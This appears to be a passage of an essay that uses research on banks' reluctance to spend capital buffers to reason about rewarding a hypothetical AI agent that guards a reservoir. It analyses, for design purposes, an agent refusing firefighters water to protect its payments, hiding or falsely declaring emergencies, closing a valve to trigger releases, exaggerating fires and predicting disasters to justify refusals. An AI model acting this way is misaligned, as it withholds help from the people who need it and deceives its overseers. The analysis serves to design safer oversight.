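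Weak demand for loans could produce a similar pattern, so Berrospide and colleagues also looked at firms whose credit lines expired at the peak of the pandemic, on dates set years earlier and unrelated to the firms' needs in 2020. Banks close to their buffers cut credit to these firms more than to similar firms whose credit lines expired later. They did not make this extra cut for their large public clients. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The estimated extra cut was 1.4 per cent a quarter in a 2021 version of the study and 4.9 per cent in a 2022 version.

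Euro area banks behaved similarly. Using detailed credit registers, Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues (2025), in *Caution*, found that banks with little room above their buffers reduced lending to companies, especially if they had also promised large credit lines that customers had not yet drawn. They also report that companies that could not switch banks employed fewer people as a result, and that state loan guarantees softened the effect.

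Lang and Menno (2026), in *A structural model of capital buffer usability*, cite a Bank of England paper by Mathur, Naylor and Rajan (2023) as further evidence that banks avoid using their buffers, but they also cite a 2021 note by Schmitz, Nellessen and colleagues that questions whether obstacles to using buffers exist and whether they affect lending much. Banks may have had no need to spend their buffers, because after supervisors relaxed the rules, euro area banks held capital worth 4.9 per cent of their risk-weighted assets above all requirements. This explains why most banks stayed out of their buffers, but not why the banks with the least room above their buffers cut lending to similar firms more than other banks did. Those banks had not yet reached their buffers, though, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of what a bank would do after losses large enough to push it into them.

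### How small a penalty is enough?

Lang and Menno calculated how large the penalty must be to keep banks out of the buffer. Their model treats all the costs of using the buffer as a single charge on the bank's loans, which they call stigma. They express it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a charge of 1 basis point on €100 billion in loans is €10 million.

After the banks have made losses, a charge of 0.5 to 3 basis points is enough to rule out an outcome in which all of them use their buffers. While other banks keep lending, competition keeps profit margins on loans thin, so a bank that shrinks gives up little profit and avoids the charge.

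Sustaining an outcome in which all banks shrink takes a larger charge. If they all cut lending, loans become scarce and margins widen, so a bank willing to use its buffer could profit from the shortage. To prevent this, the charge must be about 10 basis points when losses would force banks to shrink by 4 per cent, and about 30 when the figure is 10 per cent.

Lang and Menno assume the charge instead of measuring it, but they compare it with earlier estimates. In those estimates, a bank's overall funding cost is 2 to 4 basis points higher when its capital ratio is one percentage point lower. That is enough to discourage all banks from using their buffers together, but well below the 10 to 30 basis points needed to make them all cut lending. Bond yields rise by 15 to 30 basis points, but bonds are only part of a bank's funding. The model is therefore better evidence that widespread buffer use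 is fragile than that widespread lending cuts will follow.

Whether an AI agent spends its reserve depends on how large the penalty is compared with what the agent itself gains from spending. A bank that keeps lending earns a thin margin, while most of the benefit goes to firms and workers. If the reservoir agent earned nothing when firefighters put out a fire, even a buffer payment of 0.001 a week would make it refuse them water. Lowering the buffer payment doesn't solve this unless the agent's reward also includes the benefit to the people who need the reserve.

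### Which reasons would an AI agent share?

Behn and colleagues list many reasons for banks' reluctance, and most of them have a counterpart in an agent's reward.

| Why banks hold back | Would an AI agent have the same reason? |
|---|---|
| Formal penalties for entering the buffer | Yes, if its reward falls with the reserve |
| Market stigma, such as dearer funding and lower credit ratings | Not from investors, but overseers could recreate it |
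| The expected duty to rebuild | Yes, because it loses payments until the reserve is full again |
| Fear of a worse shock to come | Only if its model includes one |
| Benefits that go mainly to others | Yes, unless its reward counts them |

The lending studies can't show how much each reason contributes, because a bank close to its buffer faces all of them at once. But banks stayed cautious even after supervisors invited them to use their buffers, which suggests that permission alone is not enough to get them to do so.

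Abad and Garcia Pascual asked which banks would gain from spending capital worth 2.5 per cent of their risk-weighted assets on new loans if investors expected them to rebuild it later. Weighted by market value, about 54 per cent of the banks had enough capital to spend and 65 per cent could rebuild it within a reasonable time. Only 21 per cent would earn enough on the new loans to satisfy shareholders, and 3.3 per cent passed all three tests. The results depend on analysts' forecasts and a demanding standard for profit, but they show how having to rebuild capital later can discourage banks from spending it now.

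Overseers can remove most of the penalties for spending reserves because they write the agent's reward, whereas bank supervisors cannot order investors to ignore a falling capital ratio. But overseers could accidentally recreate market stigma if they replaced or retrained every agent whose reserve fell sharply, without asking why it fell. This would select for agents that never spend their reserves.

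### Hoarding without a rule

Fear can stop banks from using a reserve even when no rule penalises them for using it. Goodhart describes how banks hoarded money in 2007, when the market for three-month loans between banks dried up. Overnight cash was usually plentiful, but banks worried about meeting future commitments and about the solvency of other banks, so they kept their funds or bought government debt. The international committee of bank supervisors had tried and failed to agree on a liquidity standard in the 1980s, so the banks were not protecting an international minimum.

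Spending a reserve can also make the shock worse. A country may hold foreign currency to support its own currency when investors sell. Suppose it has $100 billion and investors withdraw $10 billion. If every dollar it spends leads nervous investors to withdraw another 50 cents, the final cost is $20 billion. If every dollar leads them to withdraw another 90 cents, the country loses the whole $100 billion. A government that fears this reaction may have good reason to leave its reserves alone, even though it built them up for such a crisis.

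Water in a reservoir is safer to spend, because releasing it does not cause more fires or dry weeks. But if residents saw the water level falling and began filling their bathtubs, releasing water would also increase demand for it. Overseers therefore need to know how people will react to a drawdown before they decide that an agent is wrong to refuse one.

### When is it right to hold back?

A crisis may get worse, and a reserve spent in the first week is not available in the fifth. Behn and colleagues describe this trade-off for banks. Banks that keep lending early in a crisis have less capital for later losses, but their lending can also make the recession milder and so reduce those losses.

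For the reservoir, overseers can compare the two uses of each unit. Spending it is right if

value of the unit now > Σ γᵗ × (chance that the unit prevents collapse in week t) × cost of collapse

where the sum runs over the weeks until the reservoir has replaced the unit. Suppose collapse costs 1,000, and at most one sudden loss of 1 to 50 units can happen before the reservoir refills, with every size equally likely. The table shows how many of the 40 units the agent should give the firefighters. The agent's own model leaves out these losses, so its choice depends only on the buffer payment of 0.1 a week.

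| Chance of a sudden loss each week | Units the agent should release | Units it does release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 32 |
| 1 in 100, because the fire threatens the main pipe | 34 | 32 |
| 1 in 20, because the fire has reached the pipe | 22 | 32 |

The agent is too cautious in the first case and too generous in the last. In the middle case it is nearly right, but only by luck. Overseers who saw just that case could easily conclude that the agent was using good judgement.

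They can tell the difference by repeating the request in simulation and changing only the danger ahead. A cautious agent releases more as the danger falls, while an agent that is only protecting its payments releases the same amount each time. Refusing to release the top 20 units is another sign that an agent is protecting its payments. A stock of 80 could lose 50 units and still be at the threshold, so holding back those 20 protects no one in this example.

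The overseers should get their forecast from someone other than the agent, because the agent could justify any refusal to spend reserves by predicting a disaster. A single outcome is also a poor test of whether a refusal was right. If the chance of a sudden loss is 1 in 100 each week for ten weeks, there is about a 90% chance that no loss occurs, and the saved water will then look wasted even if saving it was right.

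Independent forecasters can make mistakes too. In the exchange *Misdiagnosing Bank Capital Problems* (Goodhart, Bulow and Klemperer, 2021), Goodhart defends the taxi story against a model in which, as he reads it, the probabilities of shocks are common knowledge. He argues that in many crises people did not see the danger coming. In 1914, for example, the City of London was doing ordinary business with future enemies almost until the day war was declared.

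### Making the reserve spendable

A reward shapes behaviour through training, so overseers can't expect a trained agent to respond if they change the reward in the middle of a fire. The agent must have learned what an emergency signal means before it receives a real one. If emergencies are rare in the training data, overseers should add many simulated ones. They can change the reward in at least four ways.

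**Releasable buffers.** Bank regulators can raise one part of the buffer, up to 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, in good times and lower it in a crisis. A bank whose capital then falls is not in breach and faces no penalty. Abad and Garcia Pascual estimate that if the whole drawdown came from this kind of buffer, the share of banks willing to spend it would rise from 3.3 to 19 per cent. But regulators can release only what banks have already built up. Many euro area countries had set this buffer at zero when the pandemic began, and cuts in buffer requirements across the euro area freed a little over €20 billion, compared with €120 billion from other supervisory relief.

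The reservoir's overseers could lower the target from 100 to 60 units during a fire and still pay the agent in full if it held 60. If the agent could also sell water at a price of 1 per unit, it would gain 40 by selling the released units, so it would benefit from the overseers declaring as many emergencies as possible. The overseers therefore have to specify who receives the released water. The European Central Bank took a similar precaution in 2020, when it relaxed capital rules but recommended that banks pay no dividends.

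**A weaker buffer term.** Overseers could instead cut the weekly payment for each unit from 0.1 to 0.02 in an emergency. The agent would release all 40 units if the lower rate applied until the reservoir was full again. It would release 36 if the lower rate applied only for the two weeks of the fire, because it would expect to lose the full payment on missing units during most of the refilling.

This change gives the agent a reason to hide emergencies, since declaring one would cut its income from a full reservoir from 7 to 1.4 a week. A fixed compensation of 5.6 would remove that reason at a stock of 100, but would give the agent a reason to declare false emergencies at lower stocks. At 40 units, it would earn 1 in an ordinary week and 5.8 in an emergency. Overseers would have to base the compensation on the stock just before the emergency, and check that the agent had not declared one because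 it expected the stock to fall anyway.

The agent could keep earning reward for the 40 units that met a need as if they were still in the reservoir, with this credit shrinking by 2 units a week as the water returns. The release would not reduce its reward, and it would still have a reason to refill on time. But if the agent also earned 1.5 for each unit delivered, a fire would add 60 to its reward with no offsetting loss, so it would gain from causing or exaggerating fires. A safer design gives no bonus for emergency deliveries and penalizes the agent for refusing a valid request. The agent then earns the same reward whether or not there is a fire, provided that it cannot prevent people from making requests.

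The European Central Bank promised not to make banks start rebuilding their buffers before their losses had peaked. Abad and Garcia Pascual suggest also announcing in advance that banks will have to restore only part of what they use, perhaps half, over at least three years. They estimate that this, combined with a larger releasable buffer tailored to each bank, would raise the share of banks willing to use their buffers to 37 per cent.

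The rate at which the credit shrinks determines how fast the agent has to refill the reservoir. If the credit shrank by 4 units a week, the agent could keep up only by cutting the town's supply from 8 units to 6. If it shrank by 1 unit a week, the agent could sell one of the 2 units the reservoir gains each week, so it would have a reason to claim that faster refilling was impossible. The stock would also take 20 weeks instead of ten to climb from 60 to 80, leaving the town exposed to a second shock for twice as long.

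### Who declares the emergency?

An agent that can declare an emergency can decide when it is exempt from preserving the reserve. The firefighters know more about the fire, but they may ask for too much water if using it has no downside for them. Overseers can weigh both sides, but they may act too late. An automatic trigger is fast, but the agent may be able to set it off. For example, if the rule released water whenever pressure in the town's pipes fell, the agent could close a valve to lower the pressure.

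A release rule specifies when a reserve may be spent, by whom, and how fast it must be rebuilt. For the reservoir, the rule could let firefighters draw the top 20 units immediately, because those units are not needed to cover any loss the overseers expect. Further withdrawals would need approval from someone who gains nothing from water sales or the agent's score. After every emergency, an independent investigator would check whether the need was real, how it began, and where the water went.

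The rule also affects how much the agent saves beforehand. Goodhart compares generous bank rescues to rescuing people who build houses on a flood plain, which encourages more building there. Banks that expect the central bank to lend freely in a crisis have little reason to hold liquid assets. He cites figures showing that these fell from about 30 per cent of British clearing banks' total assets in the 1950s to about 1 per cent in 2007. Refusing all help is also dangerous, because it can lead to bank runs and failures. If regulators do set minimum levels, he wants penalties that rise in steps as a bank falls further below them, instead of a single cutoff.

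Overseers can apply the same idea by crediting the agent only for water used in the emergency. If the agent had let the stock fall to 70 before the fire, it would receive credit for the 40 units the firefighters used but not for the 30 that were already missing.
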